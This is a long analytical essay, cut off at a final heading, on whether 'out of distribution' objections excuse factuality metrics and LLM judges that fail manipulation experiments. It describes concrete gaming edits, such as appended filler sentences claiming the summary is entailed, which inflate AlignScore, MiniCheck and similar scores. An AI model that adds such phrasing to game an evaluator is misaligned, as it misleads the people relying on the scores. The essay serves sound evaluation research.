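# Out-of-distribution objections to manipulation experiments on factuality metrics

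## Factuality metrics, manipulation experiments and the objection to them

A factuality metric is a program that takes a source text and a text generated from it, usually a summary, and scores how well the source supports the generated text. Language models write fluent summaries that sometimes contain claims that are not in their sources. Checking each summary by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers and companies use these metrics to compare models and sometimes to train them.

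A manipulation experiment is one way to test whether a factuality metric deserves trust. The experimenter changes a summary in a controlled way, scores it again, and checks whether the score changes as it should. Several well-known metrics do badly on these tests. A common defence is that the altered summaries are "out of distribution", meaning unlike the texts the metric's makers had in mind, and that errors on them therefore show little about how the metric performs in ordinary use.

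Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, write a metric of this type as a function F(x, y), where x is the input (here the source) and y is the output being evaluated. "Reference-free" means that the function doesn't compare y with a human-written reference answer. The notation doesn't restrict y, and in practice the programs return a score for almost any string.

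### Support by a source is not truth

The name "factuality metric" is a little misleading, because these programs score factual consistency, which is a relation between two texts. Suppose an article mentions Paris without saying where it is, and a summary adds that Paris is the capital of France. The addition is true, but the article doesn't support it. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) call such a summary "accurate but inconsistent", and a consistency metric should mark it down.

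In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used human evaluators to check several neural summarisers and found that all of them produced a substantial amount of content unsupported by the source. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, then showed that much of this kind of content is nevertheless true and can be useful background. Whether claims are checked against the source or against outside knowledge can also change which summaries score higher. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), four tools that check claims against outside knowledge scored human-written summaries higher than model-written ones, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. Model-written summaries had scored higher in earlier studies that checked only against the source.

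This means that adding a true sentence to a summary lowers the correct consistency score if the source doesn't contain that fact.

### How the metrics arrive at a score

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) scores a summary by question answering. The program picks out the names and nouns in the summary, generates a question to which each is the answer, and answers those questions from the source. The more words each answer shares with the original name or noun, the higher the score. Only literal overlap counts, so "ACL" against "Association for Computational Linguistics" scores zero. A second set of questions, generated from the source, measures how much of the important content the summary covers, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts. QuestEval therefore measures coverage as well as consistency, and an edit that changes only coverage can change the score.

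SummaC relies on entailment. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The program splits source and summary into sentences and runs the model on every pair, which gives a table of probabilities $E_{ij}$ that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$. The simplest version keeps the best support for each summary sentence and averages over the $N$ sentences of the summary:

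$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

In Laban and colleagues' worked example, three summary sentences have best values of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Deleting the unsupported third sentence raises the score to 0.985, as it should. But padding the summary with a fourth sentence that scored 0.99 would also raise the score, to 0.75, with the unsupported sentence still in place. A trained variant, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small learned layer that uses the whole distribution of probabilities for each sentence, but it still averages over sentences at the end.

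Other metrics are models trained specifically for scoring. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces one of these, UniEval, which gives the language model T5 a yes/no question about the summary and computes P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). Its good training examples were human-written summaries, and its inconsistent ones were summaries of the same kind altered by rules, such as swapping a name, changing a number or replacing a word with its opposite. For consistency, UniEval also scores each sentence separately and averages the scores.

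AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task. It splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (word pieces), scores each summary sentence against each chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*).

MiniCheck checks a single claim against a single document. It returns a score, and by default a claim that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes training data made with GPT-4, including documents that support a claim only if the reader combines two sentences, and near-copies that omit one of those sentences. The best version of the model matched GPT-4's accuracy at about a four-hundredth of the cost.

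An LLM judge is a general large language model instructed to score or compare outputs, and it needs no special training. The prompt for ChatGPT-DA ("direct assessment") comes from *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023). It contains a request for a score from 0 to 100, an explanation that consistency concerns whether the facts in the summary agree with those in the article, and both texts. The judge scores the summary as a whole rather than averaging scores for its sentences.

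### Validation against human labels

The usual evidence for a metric is that it agrees with people. Annotators label a fixed set of summaries, the metric scores the same set, and the developers report a correlation or an accuracy. One popular set is SummEval, in which three experts rated machine summaries of news articles for consistency and three other qualities. On its consistency ratings, Scialom and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.42 for QuestEval, and Wang, Liang and colleagues reported 0.51 for their ChatGPT prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 would mean none. Laban and colleagues pooled six labelled sets and reported a balanced accuracy of 74.4 per cent for SummaC-Conv, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

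The practice continues with newer models. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares judges with expert ratings of 320 SummEval summaries and finds chance-corrected agreement on consistency of 0.64 for one open-weight judge and 0.53 for another. Frontier judges do better on some material. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, five of them reached between 0.77 and 0.88 on a similar scale. How well a judge can substitute for a person varies greatly between datasets, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) found on the SummaC sets.

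That variation is expected, because a metric's agreement with human raters depends on the texts used to test it. Durmus and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical test of dialogue quality. If every reply in the test set is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense, a simple grammar checker will agree very well with human raters, even though it doesn't measure whether a reply is good conversation.

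They also found a case among real summarisation systems. "Density" measures the length of the passages a summary copies from its article, and doesn't directly measure whether the rest is correct. Yet it identified which of two systems people found more faithful 81 per cent of the time, about as often as two trained metrics, FactCC (79) and DAE (80). They then kept only the systems that rewrite heavily and are still mostly faithful, a group that included most of the best systems of the time. On these, density fell to 40 per cent and both trained metrics to 38, which is worse than chance.

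The labels are also weak because annotators may not follow the usual definition, by which one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary inconsistent. To test this, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five LLM judges rate the individual sentences of summaries from four benchmarks, and compared these ratings with the single human label on each summary. The human labels followed the average sentence rating more closely than the lowest rating for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Depending on the benchmark, 2 to 40 per cent of the summaries that people had passed contained a sentence that all five judges rejected. An annotator checked a sample of those sentences against the sources and found that 50 to 89 per cent were genuine errors.

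I think this is a problem for validation in particular, because SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore all average over sentences. If the human labels also tend to reflect an average over sentences, comparing a metric with them will do little to reveal that good sentences can offset a bad one in its score.

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten labelled datasets. Almost all the claims in the collection are unedited model outputs, with no errors inserted by hand. This is a sensible way to estimate a metric's performance on ordinary outputs, but it gives no information about performance on kinds of output that the collection doesn't contain.

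### What altering a summary adds

A manipulation experiment creates those missing cases. It compares two versions of a summary against the same source, so the experimenter needs to know only how the correct score should change between versions, not the correct score of either one. An edit that leaves the factual content unchanged, such as a paraphrase, is called a benign edit, and it should not change the correct score.

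Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied seven kinds of edit to summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. They had GPT-4o make changes such as paraphrasing the summaries, simplifying them, swapping in synonyms, or turning statements into equivalent negations ("closed" into "not open"), and used an entailment model to check that the edits preserved the facts. The scores of all six metrics changed to some degree. MiniCheck was among the most stable, but it did less well on the negations, especially in legal text.

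When Wang, Kulkarni and Qi removed the comma from "2,000 ft" in a correct claim about the typical height of the Blue Ridge Mountains, AlignScore's rating fell from 0.98 to 0.02. Introducing an error should lower the score, but when they misspelt the name of Napoleon's bride, Marie Louise, as "Mari Louze", the rating fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

Other edits look much stranger. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added filler phrases to summaries. These are sentences or fragments with no factual content about the subject. One summary gave a UK release date for the PlayStation 4, and AlignScore rated it 0.33. Adding the sentence "The summary entails the information the document discusses" to the end raised the rating to 0.76. This example is hand-picked, but average scores also rose for most of the metrics tested.

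### The objection and the reply

The objection is clearest in that last example, since few summarisers end a summary with a statement that the article entails it. According to the objection, a trained scorer can be expected to work on inputs like those used to train and test it, so an absurd score for a very unusual input is little evidence about its scores for normal ones.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make a general version of this objection about benchmarks for language understanding, not factuality metrics. They argue that adversarial, out-of-distribution test sets ensure that current models do poorly while obscuring the abilities that the tests should measure. They add that, for any model that makes errors, someone could build a benchmark consisting entirely of those errors. However, they accept that experts can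 usefully build small diagnostic sets to study a specific type of failure, and a manipulation experiment is arguably closer to such a set than to a leaderboard.

Ramprasad and Wallace concede that people may view their altered summaries as out of distribution. They reply that factuality metrics are meant to score arbitrary model outputs, so it is unclear what "in distribution" would mean.

Neither position settles much as it stands. The out-of-distribution objection is weak for the missing comma, since numbers appear both with and without commas in ordinary writing, but it is stronger for the appended sentence. Pointing out that the text was altered is not enough, because SummaC-Conv, UniEval and MiniCheck all learned partly from examples made by a program or another model. The objector has to explain what is unusual about these particular alterations and why that should excuse the error.

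Researchers who run manipulation experiments have to decide which edits to include and how much to conclude when a metric fails. Reviewers have to decide whether "out of distribution" is a reason to discount the result. Leaderboard operators such as Vectara, which ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content, need to know whether a model could rank high because of how it phrases its summaries.

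The stakes are different for people who train models against a metric. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, use SummaC-Conv and a text-similarity metric to decide which of two summaries a model should learn to prefer. They regard single metrics as unreliable, so they keep only the pairs on which both metrics agree. In a set-up like theirs, the metric helps shape the outputs it will later score, so texts that are rare today may become more common.

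## Naming the distribution that an output is said to fall outside

A summary can be "out of distribution" only relative to a reference distribution, meaning a collection of texts and how often each kind of text occurs in it. The claim is incomplete without a named reference distribution, and the objection that Ramprasad and Wallace answer lacks one.

The default distribution is usually the training set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, defines out-of-distribution data as any sample outside the in-distribution set. Its example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. Foxes and houses are out of distribution for this classifier, and so are dogs of a breed missing from the training photographs. If the training set included that breed, the same dogs would be in distribution.

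Language researchers don't use the term consistently. Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, surveyed 18 papers that test models on out-of-distribution or "out-of-domain" text. The test texts came from a different dataset than the training texts in 11 papers, and from another part of the same dataset in three. The other four papers used both arrangements. So two reviewers could agree on every fact about a summary and still disagree about whether it is out of distribution.

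### Training, validation and use

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) suggests asking what data are available and what we want to generalise to. For a factuality metric, the available data are the texts its developers fitted it on (the training distribution) and the texts on which they compared it with human labels (the validation distribution). We want to generalise to the texts that users give it (the use distribution).

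The training distribution differs from metric to metric. A summary with a swapped name resembles some of UniEval's training examples but may be unfamiliar to a metric trained on other data. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are also all built on general language models (T5, RoBERTa and Flan-T5) that had already learned from a great deal of other text, so an objector who names the training distribution should say whether it includes that earlier text.

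A metric's input is a pair, a source and an output, so a plainly worded summary of a court judgment may be unusual input for a metric fitted on news, even if no sentence in the summary would look odd by itself.

If the defence excuses errors on outputs that fall outside the validation distribution, it also excuses errors on ordinary summaries from current models, and scoring those is the main reason for having a metric. Ramprasad and Wallace point out that the older benchmarks consist mainly of summaries by fine-tuned models that predate modern large language models. Newer models make different kinds of error, so a metric that did well on those benchmarks may not do well on current outputs. Newer benchmarks such as LLM-AggreFact narrow the gap between validation data and current outputs, but it can reopen as models change.

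The use distribution is the natural choice for someone deciding whether to trust a score, though that depends on which uses the developers claimed for the metric. It is also the hardest to specify, because a newspaper and a hospital will run the same metric on quite different pairs, and the pairs at each will soon change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the target distribution for language models as "not fixed once and for all", partly because it depends on the model's own behaviour.

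### When nobody outside can see the training data

An LLM judge may have had no training on factuality, in which case the closest thing to a training distribution is its pretraining corpus. Outsiders can't inspect that corpus for most commercial models. The same problem arises in other tests of language models. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) needed out-of-distribution data for a model whose training data were unavailable, and settled for a set of product reviews and a set of medical diagnoses, both released in 2022. The paper suggests considering these datasets "out-of-example", meaning that ChatGPT had presumably not seen those items but may well have seen similar ones.

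*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test generalisation, makes the same complaint about large models in general. Researchers who cannot control how the test data relate to the training data will find it hard to tell whether a good result reflects generalisation. The review also notes that some developers had begun to release training data with their models. If a judge were built on such a model, someone could at least search the training data for a disputed phrase.

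Even access wouldn't fully settle which outputs fall outside the distribution. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text, argues that the boundary between in and out of distribution becomes ill-defined when training data come from the open world. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) says that a mathematical characterisation of out-of-distribution data in natural language "remains elusive". A judge's input also includes its instructions, so a common sort of summary might appear inside a very uncommon scoring prompt.

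One way round the problem is to use a model whose training data are known. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typos. They could therefore say with some confidence that a misspelt word was out of distribution for that model. They then put typos into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. With typos in 5 per cent of the words, accuracy fell from 82.1 to 74.9 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent for GPT-5-thinking-nano. Suresh and colleagues also describe these inputs as out of distribution, which is harder to defend because text from the web is full of typos, but the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on that label.

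The same uncertainty affects the factuality experiments. ChatGPT-DA's scores barely changed when Ramprasad and Wallace added filler phrases. A defender of the other metrics could say that this was because ChatGPT's pretraining data included such phrases. If its scores had jumped, a defender of ChatGPT-DA could have said that the phrases were missing from that data. Nobody can test either explanation without the corpus, so reviewers shouldn't give much weight to arguments that rely on a closed model's pretraining distribution.

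### Three altered texts against four distributions

The table compares three kinds of altered text from Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments with each of the four candidate distributions. The entries are judgements rather than counts, and are based on how developers built the data.

| Altered text | Training texts of a specialised metric | Validation texts | Texts in ordinary use | Pretraining corpus of an LLM judge |
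|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrased summary | Usually inside | Inside for benchmarks of recent models; doubtful for older ones | Inside | Almost certainly inside |
| A summary followed by "The summary entails the information the document discusses" | Probably outside | Outside | Outside, unless a summariser has learned to add such sentences | Unknown for a closed model |
| "The document discusses" as the whole output | Outside | Outside | Outside, except perhaps when an output breaks off early | The words are inside; their use as a complete summary is unknown |

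Only the paraphrase falls inside nearly every reference distribution, so an objector who wants to dismiss errors on paraphrases has to choose an unusually narrow one. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses such a distribution. Its in-distribution prompts share one fixed wording and quote passages of 10 to 64 words from a Harry Potter book, so a reworded prompt is out of distribution, and so is a prompt with a 128-word passage. This use of the term is fine because the paper names the set, but a factuality metric that worked only for one wording would be of little use.

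The example also shows that "inside" has to refer to a kind of text. Almost every new summary is a string no one has written before, so requiring an exact match would put nearly all of them outside the distribution. Someone has to decide how broad each kind is, and whether the filler phrases fall inside depends heavily on that decision.

Those phrases are less unusual than they look. Ramprasad and Wallace found them by taking the top fifth of summaries by each metric's score and searching for two-word sequences that were especially characteristic of them. The results included "the document" and "document discusses". Real summaries do contain these words, presumably followed by the document's topic, so the odd part is that the phrases stop before naming one.

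What the underlying model scores also depends on how the metric divides its input. SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore score a summary sentence by sentence. When the filler is a separate sentence, the model never scores the strange combination in the table's second row. It scores the filler separately from the original sentences, which are as ordinary as before. MiniCheck can take the whole text as one claim. In a hand-picked example, its score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below its 0.5 threshold, when the experimenters appended "The document discusses."

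Even when a text does fall outside the named distribution, a model may still handle it well. ChatGPT-DA coped with the filler, whatever its corpus contained. Pokharel and Agrawal trained models on each of twelve datasets and tested them on two others for the same task. Results were usually worse on the other datasets, but a model trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, scored 0.49 on that dataset's own test questions and 0.84 on those of another dataset. Guerin et al. (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that people who build monitors for deployed models should judge a monitor by whether it discards incorrect predictions, because success at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

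### "Difference in distribution" and four narrower types

A common formal definition compares whole distributions rather than kinds of input. *Explanation Shift* (2023), for instance, defines a new dataset as out of distribution if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this standard definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They warn that ambiguous use of the term may lead people to believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data when the progress holds only in limited cases. The objection to manipulation experiments invites the opposite mistake, because someone may dismiss a failure as a general hazard of out-of-distribution data when it comes from one specific and quite modest change.

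The definition is too broad for factuality metrics. If 60 per cent of the validation summaries are about news but only 50 per cent of a user's are, the two distributions differ, so everything the user scores comes from an out-of-distribution dataset. The definition also can't be used to tell whether a single text is out-of-distribution, because an ordinary news summary could have come from either collection.

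Deciding whether a single text falls outside a distribution requires a further rule, and the possible rules disagree. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) discusses several in an appendix. One could count an input as outside if the reference distribution could never produce it, or if its probability density falls below some threshold. Low probability is an unreliable guide, though. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Information theorists handle this with the "typical set", which here contains the sequences with roughly 60 heads, but according to the appendix, a criterion based on it would have to look at sets of inputs rather than individual ones. Practical detectors, including those that use perplexity (how improbable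 a text is under a language model), involve the same choices.

Farquhar and Gal replace the single term "out-of-distribution" with four: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names alone, most manipulation experiments produce transformed distributions, because the experimenter applies the same operation to each of a set of ordinary summaries, such as rewording it or adding a sentence. Summaries from a new model, or of a new type of document, would form a related distribution. A constant phrase submitted in place of every summary fits "synthetic" best, since someone constructed it without using any summary. It could also belong to the complement, which contains the texts that the reference distribution leaves out. These categories can overlap. For example, a GPT-4 paraphrase is a transformed summary, but it also resembles the output of a related summariser,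 so a careful author would report the operation along with the label.

There is a mathematical reason to insist on the operation. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) points out that, for data represented as points in ordinary space and under mild assumptions, some transformation turns any given distribution into any other. "Transformed" therefore excludes almost nothing until we say which transformations we allow. The useful ones leave the right answer alone. Adapted to a metric $F$ that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the paper's measure of error on transformed data becomes

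$$\text{err}(F, T) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[F(x, T(y)) \neq c(x,y)\big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of ordinary source and summary pairs, $T$ is the edit, and $c(x,y)$ is the correct verdict on the original summary. The formula makes sense only if the edit preserves the correct verdict. Given that, we can count errors on the edited summaries using the answers for the unedited ones.

### A rare output still has a correct score

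Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur while the rule that fixes the correct answer for each input stays the same. For a factuality metric the input is the pair of source $x$ and output $y$. Writing $s$ for the correct score, the definition is

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x,y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x,y), \qquad p_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x,y) = p_{\text{test}}(s \mid x,y).$$

Factual consistency fits this definition almost by construction, because whether an article supports a summary depends on what the two texts say, not on how common the summary's wording is. If an article reports that a bridge opened in May, a summary that says so is right on that point, even if only one summariser in a million would word it that way.

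In many other prediction tasks, the correct output for the same input can change. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* mentions tools for users whose preferences change over time. A film that was a correct recommendation in March may be a wrong one in October, even though the user and the film's description are the same. An old model's error is understandable in that case because the rule it learned no longer holds. This defense doesn't apply to a factuality metric that lowers its score when someone removes a comma, because the rule for judging factuality hasn't changed.

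A defender might reply that the right comparison is with an input that has no correct answer. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues) separates two cases in image classification. In the first, the images change but their correct labels don't, as when someone blurs a photograph of a dog. In the second, the image belongs to a category the classifier never learned, so a program that can answer only "cat" or "dog" will be wrong about a fox.

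I think this reply is somewhat convincing when the complete output is "The document discusses". That fragment makes no claim about the subject, so it is debatable whether the source supports it, fails to support it, or neither. But this would still be true if half of all summaries consisted of those three words. The reply isn't convincing for paraphrases or for real summaries with added filler, because they still make the same claims as before, and the source either supports those claims or doesn't.

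Human labels are less stable than the property they stand for, because different annotators can label the same pair differently. This is a reason to check the labels in both sets, regardless of how unusual the outputs are.

The reference distribution can still help explain why a metric failed, and here it matters whether an output was rare in training or absent altogether. Suppose filler phrases appear in 1 per cent of a metric's training texts, and the metric is wrong on 0.1 per cent of all its training texts. Even if every error involved filler, the metric would be wrong on at most a tenth of the training texts with filler. If the training texts contain no filler, this argument puts no limit on the metric's error rate for texts with filler. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a general result along these lines. With enough training examples, a rule that fits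 them all will also do well on a new distribution, provided that the new distribution doesn't concentrate on events that were too improbable in the old one. The paper concedes that the theorem doesn't cover most cases of practical interest, because the new distribution may include points that never occurred in training.

So an objector who shows that the training data contained no filler has found a plausible cause of the error, but the score is still wrong.

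### Average accuracy depends on the mixture

Frequencies do matter once we move from single scores to averages. Imagine a metric that is right on 90 per cent of ordinary outputs and 20 per cent of odd ones. If a fraction $w$ of all outputs is odd, its overall accuracy is

$$A(w) = 0.9(1-w) + 0.2w = 0.9 - 0.7w.$$

The metric is right 89.3 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of the outputs are odd, and 55 per cent of the time when half are odd. It makes the same decision on any given pair in both cases.

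The first figure also shows how a validation study can miss the weakness. On 1,000 labelled summaries, an accuracy near 90 per cent has a sampling standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. The odd outputs lower accuracy by only 0.7 points, too little to notice against that error. *Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) presents the general version as a thought experiment in which the training distribution puts most of its weight on inputs that the model predicts well and little on those it predicts badly. A good average on that distribution is little evidence of good performance on another, unless we can bound how far the two differ.

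Changing the proportion of odd outputs can also reverse a comparison between metrics. A second metric might be right on 86 per cent of ordinary outputs and 80 per cent of odd ones. If 1 per cent of outputs are odd, it is less accurate overall than the first metric, at 85.9 per cent against 89.3. If half are odd, it is more accurate, at 83 per cent against 55. The two are equally accurate when 6.25 per cent of outputs are odd. A claim that one metric is more accurate than the other is therefore neither true nor false until the proportion of odd outputs is specified.

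This can happen even when none of the outputs is new. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) discusses medical algorithms trained on people of all ages that clinics then use mostly on the elderly. The training data included 80-year-olds, so these patients aren't out of distribution in the usual sense, but if the algorithm is weaker on older patients, its average accuracy will drop. Someone who validates a factuality metric mainly on short news summaries and then uses it mainly on long legal ones runs the same risk.

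A manipulation experiment by itself supplies the accuracy on odd outputs, or at least evidence about it, but not $w$. Critics who conclude from filler phrases that a metric's leaderboard scores are mostly wrong have assumed a value for $w$, so the out-of-distribution objection is a fair answer to them. It doesn't answer the narrower claim that the metric got a particular pair wrong. For example, the filler sentence more than doubled AlignScore's rating of the PlayStation summary. If the filler leaves the correct score unchanged, at least one of the two ratings is wrong, however often summarisers write such sentences.

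## Deciding what a metric for any output has promised

A wrong score counts against a metric only if its developers offered the metric for texts of that kind. If they offered it only for news summaries, misjudging a poem doesn't count against it. Ramprasad and Wallace rely on this point twice. When they turn from benign edits to gaming, they acknowledge that someone could call the altered summaries out of distribution and conclude that we should have no expectations about the scores. They answer that people usually present these metrics, at least implicitly, as measuring consistency between "arbitrary document and summary candidate pairs". Their limitations section gives a similar reply, that the metrics are for "arbitrary model outputs".

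The term "candidate summary" is broader than "model output". A summary with a sentence added at the end by an experimenter is certainly a candidate summary, but it is a model output only in the sense that some model could have written it. Anyone who prefers the narrower wording therefore still has to argue that a model might write it.

### The argument in steps

Ramprasad and Wallace give the argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, which they don't do, it has four premises:

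1. The developers offer the metric for any source and any output.
2. The altered summary and its source are such a pair.
3. We know the correct score for the altered summary, or at least how it should compare with the correct score for the original.
4. The metric's scores don't fit what we know.

So the metric doesn't do what its developers promised. None of the premises refers to a distribution, so an objector who accepts all four can't avoid this conclusion by adding that the altered summary is rare. Whether premise 3 is true depends on how carefully the experimenter made the edit, and premise 4 is a measurement, so most of the disagreement is about premise 1.

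Offering a metric for any output can't mean guaranteeing that it makes no errors. *MiniCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of 74.7 per cent for its best model on the LLM-AggreFact collection, so users should expect many wrong scores. If the offer were only that the metric is right about three-quarters of the time, we would have to say on which texts, and so reopen the argument about reference distributions.

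Another reading is that the developers offer a score that depends only on support. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) proves a short proposition about claims like this. It concerns safety audits of online platforms, in which a classifier scores the content that users see. Suppose two versions of a post mean the same thing but get different scores. A platform that shows only one version exposes its users to the same content as a platform that shows only the other, but the audit reports different results for the two. One such pair therefore proves that the audit measure isn't "manipulation invariant", however common or rare either version is. Two summaries with the same factual content and different scores would prove the same about a factuality metric.

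No one offers perfect invariance, since a trained model's score will usually change a little with any change of wording. But users can reasonably expect that no simple edit, applied across many documents, will shift the scores substantially in one direction unless it changes how well the sources support the summaries. An average over many summaries can refute that expectation, though one odd pair can't, and Ramprasad and Wallace report such averages for their filler phrases.

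Developers could also state what a metric promises as a list of conditions. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes GO FIGURE, a 2021 framework that sets out five conditions for a factuality metric, the first of which is sensitivity to the degree of factual error. In the framework's tests, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which count the words two texts share, often failed as factuality measures and sometimes gave better scores to more corrupted summaries. Developers can use a condition like this to specify what a metric should do without first deciding which texts are normal.

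### No trained model handles every string

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, gives a reason to be suspicious of any failure that someone went looking for. As in the paper with Dahl, the argument starts from the fact that someone can build a test set entirely out of a model's errors. Similar models will also do badly on it, whatever their ability. Because annotators often disagree about the right answer, someone could even build a set on which a careful human scores zero. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

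Bowman's complaint applies only partly to the filler experiment. Ramprasad and Wallace did look for weaknesses, since they took their phrases from summaries that the metrics had scored highly. But they then added the phrases to all the summaries in the test, rather than keeping only the cases where the score rose. Scores could therefore have stayed flat or fallen, and for some metrics they did. QuestEval's hardly changed and ChatGPT-DA's, if anything, fell. Generic phrases that mentioned neither the summary nor the source lowered the scores of every metric. The complaint applies better to the hand-picked examples, such as the PlayStation summary, which show that an error can happen but not how often.

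Bowman also describes how people come to treat a result about one system as true of all systems. In 2017, Jia and Liang altered the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, in a way that fooled models but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 with the original passages and 39 with the altered ones. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet-Base, scored 89 and 69. Papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current deep learning.

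If filler inflates the scores of a factuality metric such as SummaC-Conv, that refutes a claim about that metric but doesn't show whether filler would also inflate a newer LLM judge's scores. A metric that passes one test isn't necessarily safe. Ramprasad and Wallace couldn't raise ChatGPT-DA's scores by adding filler, but they could by replacing the whole summary with a disclaimer about possible errors in interpreting the source.

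### Stated ranges

A clinical thermometer isn't faulty for failing to measure an oven's temperature, because its manufacturer states its range in advance. Whether the same defense works for a factuality metric that fails on manipulated outputs depends partly on what range its developers stated.

*MiniCheck* treats checking a statement against a document as one basic operation that summarisation, dialogue and question answering over retrieved documents all need. Many earlier researchers tuned a separate cut-off score for each dataset, but *MiniCheck* avoids this so that people can use the system on new tasks without adjustment. The paper acknowledges that it assumes a single document is enough to support each claim and that each sentence can be checked without the sentences before it. It also acknowledges that its training data are entirely in English and that its benchmark doesn't test evidence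 spread across several documents.

An objector could appeal to the assumption about sentences, since "The document discusses" isn't a complete sentence and a sentence about "the summary" means little on its own. But MiniCheck's developers tested whether claims need to stand alone by having GPT-4 rewrite those in seven datasets so that each made sense by itself. This changed between 11 and 57 per cent of the claims, depending on the dataset, and the best MiniCheck model scored 0.6 points lower on average with the rewritten claims. The developers still think such rewriting is necessary in general, so the assumption is a soft limit at most. The benchmark also isn't strictly limited to single sentences. Godbole and Jia (2025) point out in *Verify with Caution* that one of its datasets treats whole summaries, averaging 3.2 sentences, as single claims.

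Zhong and colleagues offer UniEval as a single evaluator for various text-generation tasks, and they tested whether it transfers to new ones without further training. They used it to score whether replies in a dialogue were "understandable", a quality it had not been trained to score. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, against 0.33 for an older metric designed for dialogue. A version trained on summaries also did a little better than a rival metric, BARTScore, at judging descriptions of restaurants and hotels (0.28 against 0.26). They state as limitations that they tried three typical tasks, all in English. None of these transfer tests concerned factual consistency, so they are evidence that UniEval is offered for broad use, but not that its consistency score works that broadly.

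AlignScore's varied training tasks suggest that its developers also wanted it to cover more than one kind of text, though training a metric broadly doesn't amount to stating its scope.

The *MiniCheck* and UniEval papers therefore claim that their metrics apply across a range of tasks. Neither says that its metric works on every possible string, so Ramprasad and Wallace are right to include the word "implicitly". A fair version of premise 1 would be that developers offer the metric for whatever a language model writes when given one of these tasks. That is narrower than "any output", but neither paper's stated limits exclude padded, evasive or unhelpful answers.

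### Honest attempts at the task

An objector might reply that some conditions are too obvious to write down. A teacher who draws up a marking scheme for essays assumes that students will try to answer the question, and doesn't list all the ways they might not. On this view, a factuality metric is meant for honest attempts at a summary, and a summary that includes a claim about its own accuracy doesn't qualify.

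Ramprasad and Wallace don't discuss this reply. It would excuse errors on "The document discusses" as a complete output, and perhaps on appended filler, but not errors on paraphrases or simplified wording, which an honest summariser might write. It also fits poorly with how developers train these metrics, since UniEval's training data includes deliberately spoiled summaries, which weren't honest attempts either.

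A further difficulty is that honesty depends on how a text was produced, while the metric receives only the text. If a careful summariser and a cheating one produce the same string, the metric will give both the same score. So if honesty is a condition, someone has to check it separately. That may be realistic for a researcher comparing a few familiar systems, but it is much less so for a public leaderboard that accepts submissions from anyone, or for automated training, where the program may produce millions of outputs that nobody reads.

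### A universal claim or a written scope

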